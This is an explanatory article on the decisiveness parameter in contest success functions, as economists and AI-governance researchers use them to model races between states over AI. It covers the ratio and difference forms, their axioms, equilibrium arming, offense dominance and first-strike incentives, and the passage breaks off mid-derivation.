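# Decisiveness of Conflict Technology in Contest Models of AI Rivalry

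## What does the decisiveness parameter measure?

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals compete for something of value by spending effort they cannot recover. Economists model lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying, patent races and wars as contests, using much the same formulas. These formulas include a decisiveness parameter, a number that sets how strongly a relative advantage in effort affects the result. At low values, the side that puts in more effort wins only slightly more often than its rival, while at high values a small advantage almost decides the outcome. Researchers who study competition between states over advanced artificial intelligence have adopted these formulas and have variously interpreted the parameter as a sign of winner-take-all stakes, an advantage for attackers, or predictable research.

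The simplest case has two states and one prize. State A puts in effort x and state B puts in effort y, where effort may mean money, soldiers, computing power or researchers' time. Neither state recovers its effort, and only the winner gets the prize. A contest success function turns the two efforts into a probability p that A wins, which rises with x and falls with y. B wins with probability 1 − p. *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, compares them to the production functions that describe a factory's output, except that the inputs work against each other.

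AI rivalry invites this treatment partly because political leaders talk about it as a competition with a winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give better reasons in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*: research involves luck, so a weaker team always has some chance of making the discovery first, and economists already use contest functions for innovation races between firms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, justify limiting the game to two players by the extreme concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. The single prize is harder to defend, and the models assume it without showing that it exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that a race needs a clearly defined goal (nobody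 runs a "GDP race"), and that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

### The two formulas

The first formula is the ratio form:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x is A's effort, y is B's effort, and the exponent m is the decisiveness parameter, a positive number. A's odds of winning, which are its chance of winning divided by B's, equal (x/y)^m. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so 110 against 100 gives the same odds as 11 against 10. The parameter m is approximately the percentage by which A's odds rise when A increases its effort by one percent and B's effort stays the same.

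Suppose A puts in 10% more than B. At m = 1, A's odds are 1.1 to 1, so its chance of winning is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. At m = 20, the same lead gives odds of 1.1^20, about 6.7 to 1, and a 0.87 chance of winning. The table also covers the case where A puts in twice as much as B.

| Decisiveness m | A's chance with 10% more effort | A's chance with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
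| 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |

At m = 0, both efforts are raised to the power zero and equal 1, so each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of its effort. As m approaches infinity, the probability that the side with the larger effort wins approaches 1, however small its lead. Economists call this limit an all-pay auction because the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays. Under Lanchester's equations of combat, the stronger side also wins with certainty. Whether a value of m between these limits counts as high depends on how large a lead rivals can realistically open up. Even at m = 20, a side with a 1% lead wins only 55% of the time.

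The second formula is the difference form:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(y − x)))

The symbols are the same, except that m now multiplies the gap between the efforts, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Each extra unit of effort by A multiplies A's odds by exp(m). If m = 0.04, a lead of 110 to 100 gives A a 0.60 chance of winning, and so does a lead of 1,010 to 1,000, because the gap is 10 units both times. In the ratio form, the second lead would barely raise A's chance above 0.50 at low m, because it is a lead of only 1%.

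Values of m from different papers may not be comparable. In the ratio form m is a pure number, but in the difference form its size depends on the units of effort, so a modeller who switches from millions of dollars to billions must multiply m by a thousand to describe the same contest. Near parity, a difference-form coefficient of 0.04 behaves like a ratio-form exponent of about 4 if both efforts are near 100, and about 40 if both are near 1,000. To interpret a claim that a race has "m = 5", a reader therefore needs to know which form the author used and how the author measured effort.

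The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued for the difference form in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). One of his two objections to the ratio form was that a side that puts in nothing must lose everything if its opponent puts in anything. Real states sometimes surrender and keep something, if only because a victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. In the difference form, with m = 0.02, a state that spends nothing against a rival's 100 still has a chance, or share, of 0.12.

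Hirshleifer's other complaint was about where extra effort helps most. He thought that in war the greatest gain comes when a side's forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, and the difference form is steepest exactly at parity. When m is above 1, the ratio form is steepest somewhere below parity. At m = 3, if the rival's effort is 100, it is steepest at an effort of about 79, where the chance of winning is one third. At m = 1 or less, the ratio form has no such point, and each additional unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before.

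Hirshleifer still expected the ratio form to suit conflicts with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Emery-Xu and colleagues choose the difference form for technology races, arguing that the size of a capability lead matters for success. That is a good reason to reject a rule under which the leader always wins, but a weaker reason to prefer the difference form to the ratio form, since the size of the lead matters in both.

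### From a lottery to "decisiveness"

The parameter comes from the study of lobbying. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described two players who bid for a political favor, a kind of spending economists call rent-seeking. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes the game as follows. Both players pay their bids, and a player's chance of getting the favor is its own bid raised to a power R, divided by the sum of both bids raised to R. With R = 1 the game is a lottery in which a player's chance equals its share of the total bids. The high bidder can lose, in their account, because the politician may have other considerations or may only imperfectly tell the bids apart. Tullock also considered an infinite R, which turns the lottery into an all-pay auction.

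Hirshleifer's 1989 paper extended the formula from politics to military combat, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. He wrote the exponent as m and the coefficient in the difference form as k, and called each a "mass effect parameter", which emphasizes the size of the forces. The abstract of *The Paradox of Power* (1991) instead refers to "the decisiveness of conflict", and that of *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) uses "the decisiveness parameter". *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) describes the parameter as a crucial determinant of who prevails, a number that "scales the degree to which force preponderance translates into differential success".

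Later works adopted the new name, though not all of them did. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a decisiveness parameter in the difference form in their model of AI and other technology races. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, has a "decisiveness coefficient" that measures sensitivity to the effort ratio in one form and to the effort gap in the other. Jia and colleagues discuss the same quantity as the noise of the contest. The new name left the algebra unchanged but brought different associations. "Decisive" suggests a result that is final and total, but the formula does not specify how much the loser loses.

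### Where the formulas come from

Tullock proposed his formula without deriving it. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, later worked out which axioms, or general conditions, lead to each form. Under the key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, the contest between any two of several competing parties depends only on those two parties' efforts. This axiom and some milder conditions imply that each side's chance of winning takes the form f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)), where f is an increasing function that converts effort into impact.

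One more axiom then determines the form of f. *New contest success functions* (2014) gives two candidates, scale invariance and translation invariance. Scale invariance means that multiplying both efforts by the same factor does not change the chances of winning. The ratio f(x)/f(y) must therefore stay the same under any common rescaling, which only power functions allow, so f(x) = x^m. Translation invariance means that adding the same amount to both efforts does not change the chances. This requires an exponential, f(x) = exp(mx), and yields the difference form.

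The axioms make a modeller's assumptions explicit. Applied to AI, scale invariance would require a 10% lead in computing power to give the same advantage between two small laboratories as between two vast national programs. Translation invariance would require a lead of 10,000 chips to give the same advantage in both cases. Neither assumption is obviously right. Every positive value of m satisfies the axioms, so they support the shape of the curve but don't indicate how steep it should be.

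A different derivation, based on chance, gives m a possible real-world meaning. It assumes that each side's performance is its effort plus a random shock, and that the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues review the result that independent shocks from the type I extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, produce exactly the difference form. If the shock multiplies effort instead of adding to it, a related distribution produces the ratio form. The two cases are equivalent, since the ratio form in x and y is the difference form in their logarithms.

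In both derivations the typical size of the shock is inversely proportional to m, so high m means little noise. This explains the numbers in the table. At m = 1 in the ratio form, a shock of ordinary size (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) multiplies or divides a side's performance by about 3.6. A 10% lead is small compared with that, so A wins barely more than half the time. At m = 20 an ordinary shock changes performance by only 6 or 7%, and A usually wins with the same lead.

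Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one and the route from capability to success is clear. Roussel and colleagues use a parameter σ that is higher when the contest is less decisive. Their race becomes deterministic as σ approaches zero, while a larger σ leaves neither state sure of victory. However, they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which is different from luck in who reaches it first. Two states might be sure that a technology is possible without knowing which of them will get there first, or doubt that it is possible but know which of them would get there first if it were.

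The ratio form can also arise without noise around effort. Jia and colleagues report a result by the economists Baye and Hoppe on innovation tournaments, in which firms pay for research trials, each trial yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. If all the trials are independent draws from the same pool, each is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 110 of the 210 trials wins with probability 110/210, or 0.52. This is Tullock's lottery with m = 1, whatever the distribution of good and bad ideas. In a companion model, where the first firm to finish wins the prize, the match with the ratio form holds only for exponents of 1 or less. Research of this kind is therefore never very decisive in the technical sense, however valuable the patent. An exponent above 1 needs some further reason, such as trials that are not independent because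 each success makes the next one easier.

### Equilibrium, and two readings of p

A contest success function gives each rival's chance of winning for given efforts. To predict which efforts rivals will choose, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Take Tullock's lottery with a prize worth 100. If two states each spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. A state that raised its spending to 30 would win 55% of the time but end up with about 24.5, and one that cut its spending to 20 would end up with about 24.4. Neither state gains by changing its spending alone, so 25 each is an equilibrium. Both would do better if neither spent anything, since each could then expect 50, but in the ratio form that truce is unstable because the smallest effort against a rival's zero wins the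 whole prize.

The difference form can make the truce stable. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is again worth 100 and m is 0.04. If neither side is exerting any effort, the first unit of effort costs a state 1 and raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is also worth 1. Further units bring in less than they cost, so neither side gains by starting. Roussel and colleagues caution that the method identifies stable outcomes but does not predict which strategy the other player will adopt.

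These calculations treated p as a probability, but from the start Hirshleifer also allowed p to be read as the share of the prize that a side obtains. A state that cares only about its average gain values a 60% chance of a prize worth 100 as much as a certain 60, so its payoff (p times the prize, minus the cost of effort) is the same on either reading, and so is the equilibrium. The outcomes differ, because one state takes the whole prize on the first reading, while the two states divide it 60 to 40 on the second.

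## How does the parameter mix prize concentration with offense dominance?

If the model's output is read as each side's share of the prize, a high value of the decisiveness parameter m gives nearly the whole prize to the side that puts in more effort. Decisiveness then looks like prize concentration, meaning how much of the total value goes to the winner, and a large m seems to indicate a winner-take-all contest. Others have read m as offense dominance, a disputed term for conditions that favor attack, or as a measure of how predictable research is.

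### Three readings of one exponent

The concentration reading fits Hirshleifer's models of anarchy, in which rivals keep only what they can hold by force. As Fearon (1996) describes these models in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, each player divides its resources between production and arms, and relative arms then determine the final distribution of resources. Hirshleifer concluded in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, he added that "success feeds on success", so one side probably ends up dominant in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

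A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two states hold 55% and 45% of all resources, fight with forces in proportion to their holdings, divide everything according to the ratio form, and repeat the process. At m = 2, the larger state has 60% after one round, 69% after two and 96% after four. At m = 0.5, its share shrinks to 52.5% after one round and keeps falling toward half. At m = 1, the shares stay at 55% and 45%.

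When the prize is divided, m affects its concentration only if efforts are unequal. If V is the value of the prize and p is the larger side's share, the two sides' takings differ by (2p − 1)V, which is zero for equal efforts whether m is 1 or 20. If p is instead a probability of winning, one side gets everything at every value of m. For example, a patent race that works like Tullock's lottery is winner-take-all even though m = 1. Anarchy can also break down without one side taking everything. In Fearon's account of Hirshleifer's logic, a high m makes extra arms so valuable that both sides want to spend all they have on them, which leaves nothing to divide.

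For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues reject the share reading. They argue that a powerful new technology may bring rewards so large, and shifts of power so sudden, that it makes little sense to treat the race as bargaining over shares of a pie. This argument is about the stakes, which their model represents with a separate parameter, enmity (η). When the technology works safely, a state gets 1 if it wins and 1 − η if its rival wins, so η is the gap between winning and losing. Their example of a small gap, even between bitter rivals, is a next-generation fighter jet. By their own criterion, such a jet should also have a high m, since it improves on an existing technology. A wholly new kind of weapon could have a low m and a very large gap.

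Fearon argues for reading the parameter as offense dominance. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and the fraction x of the territory that a state holds determines its probability p(x) of winning a war. He proposes the slope of p(x) near an even division as a natural measure of offense dominance, and notes that Hirshleifer calls the same thing decisiveness. One of his examples uses the ratio form with territory in place of effort, in which case the slope at x = 1/2 equals the exponent. With an exponent of 3, a state that goes from 50% to 51% of the territory raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

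He reasons that attack is relatively favored if small gains in strength make victory much more likely, while a flat curve gives even a small state a reasonable chance against a large one. He connects this to an older habit of describing the offense-defense balance by the force ratio an attacker needs, such as 3 to 1. The algebra partly supports him, since a large attacker does find conquest easier when m is high. In the ratio form, a side needs a force ratio of 9^(1/m) to have a 90% chance of winning, which is 9 to 1 at m = 1, 3 to 1 at m = 2 and about 1.6 to 1 at m = 5.

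However, a high m favors the stronger side whether it attacks or defends, because the formula does not distinguish between the two roles. At m = 2, a defender with three times the attacker's forces repels the attack 90% of the time.

In one of Fearon's examples, the slope measure conflicts with the ordinary meaning of offense dominance. Two states are separated by a river, and each has a significant defensive advantage while it controls all of its own bank but is open to rapid conquest once it loses part of that bank. The probability of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at the river. The slope measure classifies this as extreme offense dominance, even though the jump exists because the river protects whoever is behind it.

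*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) also describes the exponent as a "technology parameter" that rewards the rich in conventional war and the poor in guerrilla war. For example, if one side has four times the other's resources, the poorer side wins a third of the time at an exponent of 0.5, which is better than its one-fifth share of the resources. At an exponent of 2, it wins only 6% of the time. This description is closer to what the formula does, because it distinguishes the sides by strength rather than by who attacks, and guerrillas often attack first.

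Emery-Xu and colleagues use the third reading, predictable research, for technology races. They suggest that states believe m to be high when they expect research to move quickly or are certain about its key technical quantities. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that decisiveness was low at first and had risen by 1942.

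Uncertainty lowers m only if it affects the rivals differently, for instance because they bet on different estimates or designs. The quantity of uranium required, though unknown, is the same for every country, and a difficulty that reduces both sides' performance by the same factor does not change who is ahead. Uncertainty may well have affected the rivals differently in 1940, but the spread of the estimates does not establish that it did.

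Emery-Xu and colleagues add in a footnote that in models of conflict m "represents the offensive advantage", citing a later article by Fearon. Their model has separate parameters for the stakes and for predictability, but the footnote links the predictability parameter, m, to offense. A reader who learns from their work that a more decisive AI race is usually more dangerous could easily conclude that attackers' advantages cause the added danger, even though the model includes no attacks.

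### One model with three parameters

The ideas are easier to keep apart when each has its own symbol. Player 1 attacks with forces x, and Player 2 defends with forces y. Player 1's odds of winning are

p / (1 − p) = φ(x/y)^m

As before, p is Player 1's probability of winning and m is decisiveness. The new symbol φ (phi) is the attacker's advantage, which multiplies the attacker's odds of winning. At φ = 1, attacking brings no advantage. If the two sides have equal forces, the odds are 3 to 1 for the attacker at φ = 3 and 3 to 1 for the defender at φ = 1/3.

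Such weights date back to at least 1989, when Hirshleifer mentioned that one could multiply each side's effort by an effectiveness coefficient. He left this out as a straightforward extension. He later wrote that the success function can be adjusted to distinguish offense from defense, which implies that he did not think decisiveness already did so. Fearon acknowledges in a footnote that his slope measure leaves out first-strike advantages and the tactical advantages of attacking or defending. He gives a formula that includes them, with an exponent and an attacker's weight, in the same form as the odds above. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Trager uses an offense-defense balance parameter to study how states' welfare changes.

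The prize spread, S, is the payoff from winning minus the payoff from losing. If the loser receives L and each unit of force costs 1, Player 1's expected payoff is L + pS − x and Player 2's is L + (1 − p)S − y. L is the same whatever a player spends, so it does not affect how much either side arms. A contest for 100 or nothing gives the same incentive as a contest for 1,000 or 900, since S is 100 in both. Only the first is winner-take-all, because the loser in the second receives 47% of the total value. Effort in this model therefore depends on the prize spread rather than on prize concentration.

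How much force does each side choose? An extra unit of x raises the logarithm of Player 1's odds by approximately m/x, and a small change in the logarithm of the odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The extra unit is therefore worth S × m × p(1 − p)/x to Player 1. It keeps adding forces until that gain has fallen to the cost of a unit, which is 1. This gives

x = mSp(1 − p)

Player 2 faces the same calculation and arrives at the same expression for y, because p(1 − p) does not change when the players swap places. The two sides therefore arm equally. If φ = 1, equal forces mean that p = 1/2, and each side chooses

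x* = mS/4

With m = 1 and S = 100, x* is 25, as in Tullock's lottery for a prize worth 100.

The formula holds for m up to 2. At m = 2, each side spends S/2 on forces for an even chance of S, so its expected payoff is no better than L. Above 2, a side would do better to disarm and accept the loss, so x* is no longer an equilibrium. If φ differs from 1 and both sides know who will attack, the forces fall to mSφ/(1 + φ)². *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* has the same expression for m = 1, with a weight for one player's fighting skill in place of φ.

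### What spending on arms leaves open

In the formula x* = mS/4, decisiveness (m) and the prize spread (S) appear only as a product. When m = 1 and S = 100, each side arms with 25. Doubling either m or S raises this to 50. An observer who sees forces rise from 25 to 50 cannot tell whether m doubled, S doubled, or S quadrupled while m fell by half.

Economists call this an identification problem because many combinations of causes are consistent with the data, and more data of the same kind do not help. Suppose two evenly matched AI developers each spend $50 billion to get ahead of the other. In this model, mS must then be $200 billion. The two may be competing for a $200 billion advantage in something like a lottery, with m = 1, or for a $100 billion advantage in a contest where m = 2. They may also be competing for a $2 trillion advantage with m = 0.1, in which case effort hardly affects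 who wins.

Each rival is better off when S is 200 and m is 1 than when S is 100 and m is 2. In the first case, each expects to gain 100 − 50 = 50 over what the loser gets. In the second, each expects 50 − 50 = 0, because together they spend all of S. In general, they spend a fraction m/2 of S, so someone with a separate estimate of S could work out m from arming, as 4x*/S. This would be simple for a fixed cash prize, but estimates of S for leadership in AI differ enormously, and the resulting estimates of m would differ by the same factor.

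The difference form has the same problem. When efforts are equal, an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about m/4, which is worth mS/4 for a prize of S. Two unarmed rivals will stay unarmed as long as this is no more than the unit's cost of 1, so their truce is stable if mS is 4 or less. Hirshleifer's example of a stable truce, with a prize of 100 and m = 0.04, lies exactly on that boundary. Doubling either the prize or m would break the truce, because either change doubles mS.

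### What tells the parameters apart

The three parameters have different effects on who wins at given forces. Taking logarithms of both sides of the odds formula gives

log odds = log φ + m log(x/y)

The attacker's probability of winning does not depend on S. If the attacker has 60 units and the defender 40, with φ = 1 and m = 1, the attacker wins with probability 0.60 whether S is 100 or 200. Doubling m raises that probability to 0.69. A researcher with records of many conflicts could plot the log odds of an attacker's victory against the log of the force ratio. The slope of the line would be m, and its value at equal forces would give φ.

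The slope m can be estimated only from conflicts between unequal forces. When x = y, the logarithm of the force ratio is 0, so m has no effect on the odds. This makes m hard to study in closely matched powers, because they tend to arm alike and their conflicts then contain almost no information about it.

The older 3 to 1 rule combines m and the attacker's advantage φ, which the line keeps separate. If the rule means that an attacker with three times the defender's forces has an even chance of winning, then φ must be 1/3 when m = 1 and 1/9 when m = 2. A single force ratio cannot determine both m and φ, which may partly explain why Fearon finds the offense-defense balance "not clearly defined" in the literature.

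Holding forces fixed also matters when the stakes change, because a side that has more to gain may arm more. Hirshleifer varies his truce example by raising one side's valuation of the prize from 100 to 400 while keeping m at 0.04. That side then puts in about 66 units, its rival still puts in nothing, and the chances go from even to 0.93 and 0.07. The chances change because one side values the prize more and arms more, but someone who saw only the result might think the contest had become more decisive.

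The height of the line can reflect the armies' relative effectiveness as well as φ. Hirshleifer mentions a study by T. N. Dupuy of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. In Dupuy's curves, equal forces did not quite produce equal success, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units. An army keeps that advantage in both attack and defense, so a researcher would need to observe the same armies in both roles to isolate φ.

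### The motive to strike first

Suppose that two states have equal forces and each fears that the other may attack. The gain from moving first is a state's chance of winning if it attacks, minus its chance if its rival attacks. With equal forces the attacker wins with probability φ/(1 + φ) and the defender with probability 1/(1 + φ), so the first-strike edge is

(φ − 1)/(φ + 1)

The edge, which is a state's chance of winning as attacker minus its chance as defender, is zero at φ = 1 for every value of m. At φ = 3 it is 0.5, because a state wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 25% of the time if it waits too long. Fearon proposes the same difference as a measure of offense dominance "in a different sense" from his slope. In his paper, a steep slope can lead to the gradual and peaceful elimination of the weaker state, while a larger attacker's advantage narrows the range of territorial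 divisions that both states would accept.

A larger prize spread makes an existing first-strike edge more valuable, but does not create one. With φ = 3, striking first is worth 0.5 × S, which is 50 if S is 100 and 500 if S is 1,000. Whether a state then attacks depends on the costs of war and on what it could get by waiting or negotiating. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats preemptive attack and preventive war as separate kinds of commitment problem, in which states fail to reach a peaceful settlement because they cannot trust each other to keep to it. A preemptive attacker wants to strike before being struck, while a preventive attacker wants to fight before its rival grows stronger. A high m can matter for the preventive motive even if φ = 1.

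When forces are unequal, a high m can weaken the motive to strike first. For example, with φ = 3 and m = 1, a state with twice its rival's forces wins 86% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if it is attacked first, a first-strike advantage of 46 percentage points. At m = 5, it wins 99% and 91% of the time, and the advantage falls to 8 points because the stronger state is very likely to win whoever attacks first.

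A serious objection to this separation is that the model treats φ as a fixed weight on the odds, but surprise often works by destroying some of the enemy's forces, and the effect of that loss depends on m. If a first strike between two equal states destroys a tenth of the rival's forces and gives no other advantage, the first-strike edge is 0.05 at m = 1, 0.26 at m = 5 and 0.78 at m = 20. In this case φ equals (1/0.9)^m, so it grows with decisiveness. Hirshleifer's effectiveness coefficient behaves the same way because it multiplies effort before the exponent applies.

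High decisiveness can increase the danger of a first strike, but only if attacking changes the balance of forces at least a little. A cyberattack that disabled a tenth of a rival's computing power, for example, would matter far more in a steep contest than in one dominated by luck. Without such an effect, no value of m gives equal rivals a reason to attack first.

A perfectly decisive contest can still favor the defender. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which each side buys a score and the higher score wins for certain, which corresponds to an infinite m. The attacker's score also damages the territory it wants. The defender is in the stronger position, and even a small participation cost imposed on the aggressor should discourage an attack. Since the rule for winning treats both scores alike, the defender's advantage must come from the costs and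 the damage. This advantage affects what victory is worth to each side, and φ does not capture it.

φ also may not be constant. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used contest success functions to study how the offense-defense balance changes as both sides invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, increasing investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high. The three-parameter model cannot reproduce this with a fixed φ, because doubling both forces leaves x/y, and therefore the odds, unchanged.

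The table gives the effect of raising one parameter while the other two stay fixed. It assumes the ratio form, with φ as a fixed weight.

| Parameter raised | Arming by equal rivals | Odds at given forces | Motive to strike first, at equal forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize spread, S | Rises in proportion to S | No change | None if φ = 1; a given edge is worth more |
| Decisiveness, m | Rises in proportion to m, up to m = 2 | Shift toward the larger force; no change if forces are equal | None if φ = 1; no change in the edge otherwise |
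| Attacker's advantage, φ, from 1 upward | Falls, to mSφ/(1 + φ)² | Attacker's odds rise in proportion to φ | Edge of (φ − 1)/(φ + 1) |

*Contest Models of War* supplies the last arming entry for the case m = 1, and the first-strike edge is Fearon's measure applied to equal forces. The other entries are derived here from the three-parameter model. When φ is large, the arming formula stops working at a lower value of m, 1 + 1/φ, which is about 1.33 at φ = 3.

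### When one parameter is enough

A modeller might reply, with some justification, that all this was obvious to the people who built the one-parameter models and that they left things out on purpose. Fearon lists what his slope measure omits and shows how to put it back. A one-parameter model is easier to solve and its results are easier to see, and a model of bargaining over territory already includes discount rates and costs of war.

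The simplification is harmless when the only question is how much two equal rivals arm. Arming then depends on the product mS, so a modeller can set S to 1 and let m represent both. Leaving out φ is also harmless in a pure development race, where each side tries to finish first and neither can attack the other. A study that compares a steep contest with a flat one, at the same stakes and with no attacker's advantage, can isolate the effect of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues do roughly this when they vary m at a fixed level of enmity.

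The three quantities can vary separately. The lottery-like patent race combines complete prize concentration with low decisiveness, and the invasion model combines maximum decisiveness with a strong defender. The quantities might still rise together for AI, because a system that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage might raise the stakes, make a small lead more valuable and favor whoever struck first. If they always moved together, one number would be an adequate index of danger, but any claim that they do so for AI needs its own evidence.

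Mixing these quantities causes errors when someone measures one and draws a conclusion about another, or proposes a remedy that acts on only one. An agreement that guaranteed the loser of an AI race a share of the benefits would lower S without changing how much a small lead affects who wins. Better protection for data centers could lower φ but leave the value of winning unchanged. In this model, heavy and roughly equal spending on AI by two powers suggests that mS is large. It is not evidence that φ is above 1, so it gives no reason to think either power would gain by attacking first.

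## Do rivals arm more when conflict is more decisive?

Two equal rivals competing for a fixed prize S arm more as conflict becomes more decisive, until the decisiveness parameter m reaches 2. Up to that point each spends mS/4, so at m = 2 they together spend the whole prize.

### Why average spending levels off

At m = 3, under the formula, each side would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of 25. Either side would do better to drop out. But if one did, its rival could cut spending to almost nothing, and the dropout would then want to come back in. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, so in equilibrium each side draws its budget at random from a set of possible amounts.

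Baye and colleagues showed that rivals cannot, on average, spend more than the prize is worth. Some economists had thought they might, because the formula gives a total of 150 at m = 3. Either side can avoid any loss by spending nothing, so its expected gain in equilibrium is at least zero. The two expected gains add up to the prize minus total expected spending, so that spending cannot exceed the prize. In one of their examples, m is 3, the prize is worth 3 and bids must be whole numbers. Each player bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend 86% of the prize on average, compared with 100% when players can bid any amount.

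Once m passes 2, equal rivals therefore still arm by S/2 each on average, no more at m = 20 than at m = 2. This result does not depend on the exact ratio formula. In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) found an equilibrium in which effort uses up the whole prize in a wide class of contests. The main conditions are that the rules treat all rivals alike and that the chance of winning responds to effort in a particular way.

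Spending does become more erratic above m = 2. Ewerhart (2015) calculated the probabilities in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*. For a prize of 100 and m = 3, each side spends about 60 with probability 0.79, about 14 with probability 0.14, and otherwise less than 5. Amounts between 14 and 60 are a bad choice because they are too small to beat a serious effort and larger than necessary to beat a token one. About 63% of the time, both sides spend about 60, so their combined spending of about 120 exceeds the prize. For the all-pay auction, Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation*, put the chance that combined spending exceeds the prize at one half. Such overspending therefore doesn't show that either rival has miscalculated.

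The model implies that when technology makes small leads in computing power more valuable, two evenly matched AI powers spend more, but only until their combined spending equals what the winner stands to gain. This assumes either power can drop out and accept the loser's payoff, neither sees the other's budget before setting its own, and both lose what they spend. The last assumption fits a missile better than a data center, which can earn back part of its cost from paying customers. If each side recovers half of what it spends on computing power, a dollar's worth costs it 50 cents, and equal rivals in this model buy twice as much. At m = 1 and S = 100, each would buy 50 worth of computing power and lose 25. Gross spending on data centers would then overstate the cost of the rivalry.

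### Why weaker rivals give up

The rivals so far had the same stakes. When their stakes differ, more decisive conflict can lead to less arming. If winning is worth 1,600 to one state and 100 to the other, their total spending in the ratio form falls from 136 at m = 0.5 to about 94 at m = 1.

This follows from the condition behind mS/4, which is that each side spends m × p(1 − p) times its own prize. For equal rivals, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 whatever m is, but for unequal rivals it shrinks as m rises because the outcome becomes more one-sided. The state with more at stake spends 16 times as much as its rival at both m = 0.5 and m = 1, but its chance of winning rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 to about 0.055. That fall outweighs the doubling of m. The weaker side cuts its spending from 8 to 5.5 because it has little chance of winning, and the stronger side, facing less resistance,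 cuts its spending from 128 to 89.

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) combines earlier results to show that total effort by unequal rivals always rises with decisiveness and then falls. Effort peaks at a lower level of decisiveness when the rivals are more unequal. The totals below follow from Sahm's formulas, and they are averages where rivals randomize their effort.

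| Value of winning to each side | Total at m = 0.5 | Total at m = 1 | Total at m above 2 | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100, from m = 2 |
| 200 and 100 | 36 | 67 | 75 | 83, near m = 1.4 |
| 1,600 and 100 | 136 | 94 | 53 | 137, near m = 0.56 |

A two-to-one difference in stakes weakens the effect of decisiveness over most of the range but does not reverse it. Only a much larger difference reverses the effect at low m.

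Raising the favorite's stakes can lead a weaker rival to spend less even when m stays the same. Nti found in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* that raising the favorite's valuation makes the favorite spend more and the underdog less, while raising the underdog's valuation makes both spend more. At m = 1, for example, two states that each value winning at 100 spend 25 each. If one state's valuation rises to 1,600 and the other's stays at 100, the second state's spending falls to 5.5.

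Differences in cost work the same way. A state that must pay twice as much for each unit of computing power buys as much as it would if its prize were half as large. Export controls that raise a rival's costs could therefore discourage it, and more so if small leads matter a lot. But the state that is behind in AI does not necessarily have less at stake. A government that expects its rival to dominate it if it loses has a very large prize spread, however poor its chances. By Nti's result, both sides spend more when the underdog has more at stake.

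### Guns and butter

The models above treat the prize as a fixed sum from outside, but in Hirshleifer's "guns-and-butter" model, the states produce it themselves. Arms need not lead to fighting in models of this kind. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that arms can also serve as a deterrent or strengthen a bargaining position.

Hirshleifer gives each state a stock of resources, R, which it divides between fighting effort, F, and productive effort, R − F. In the simplest version, total income is the sum of both states' productive efforts, and the states divide all of it according to the ratio form. State 1 therefore receives

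p × (R₁ − F₁ + R₂ − F₂)

where p is its share. Moving one more unit from production to arms raises that share by about m × p(1 − p)/F₁, and the state gains this much of total income, I. The unit also reduces income by 1, of which the state would have received only p. At the best choice the gain equals the loss:

m × p(1 − p) × I / F₁ = p, so F₁ = m(1 − p)I

With equal resources, p is 1/2 and I is 2(R − F). The condition becomes F = m(R − F), which gives an armed share of

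F/R = m/(1 + m)

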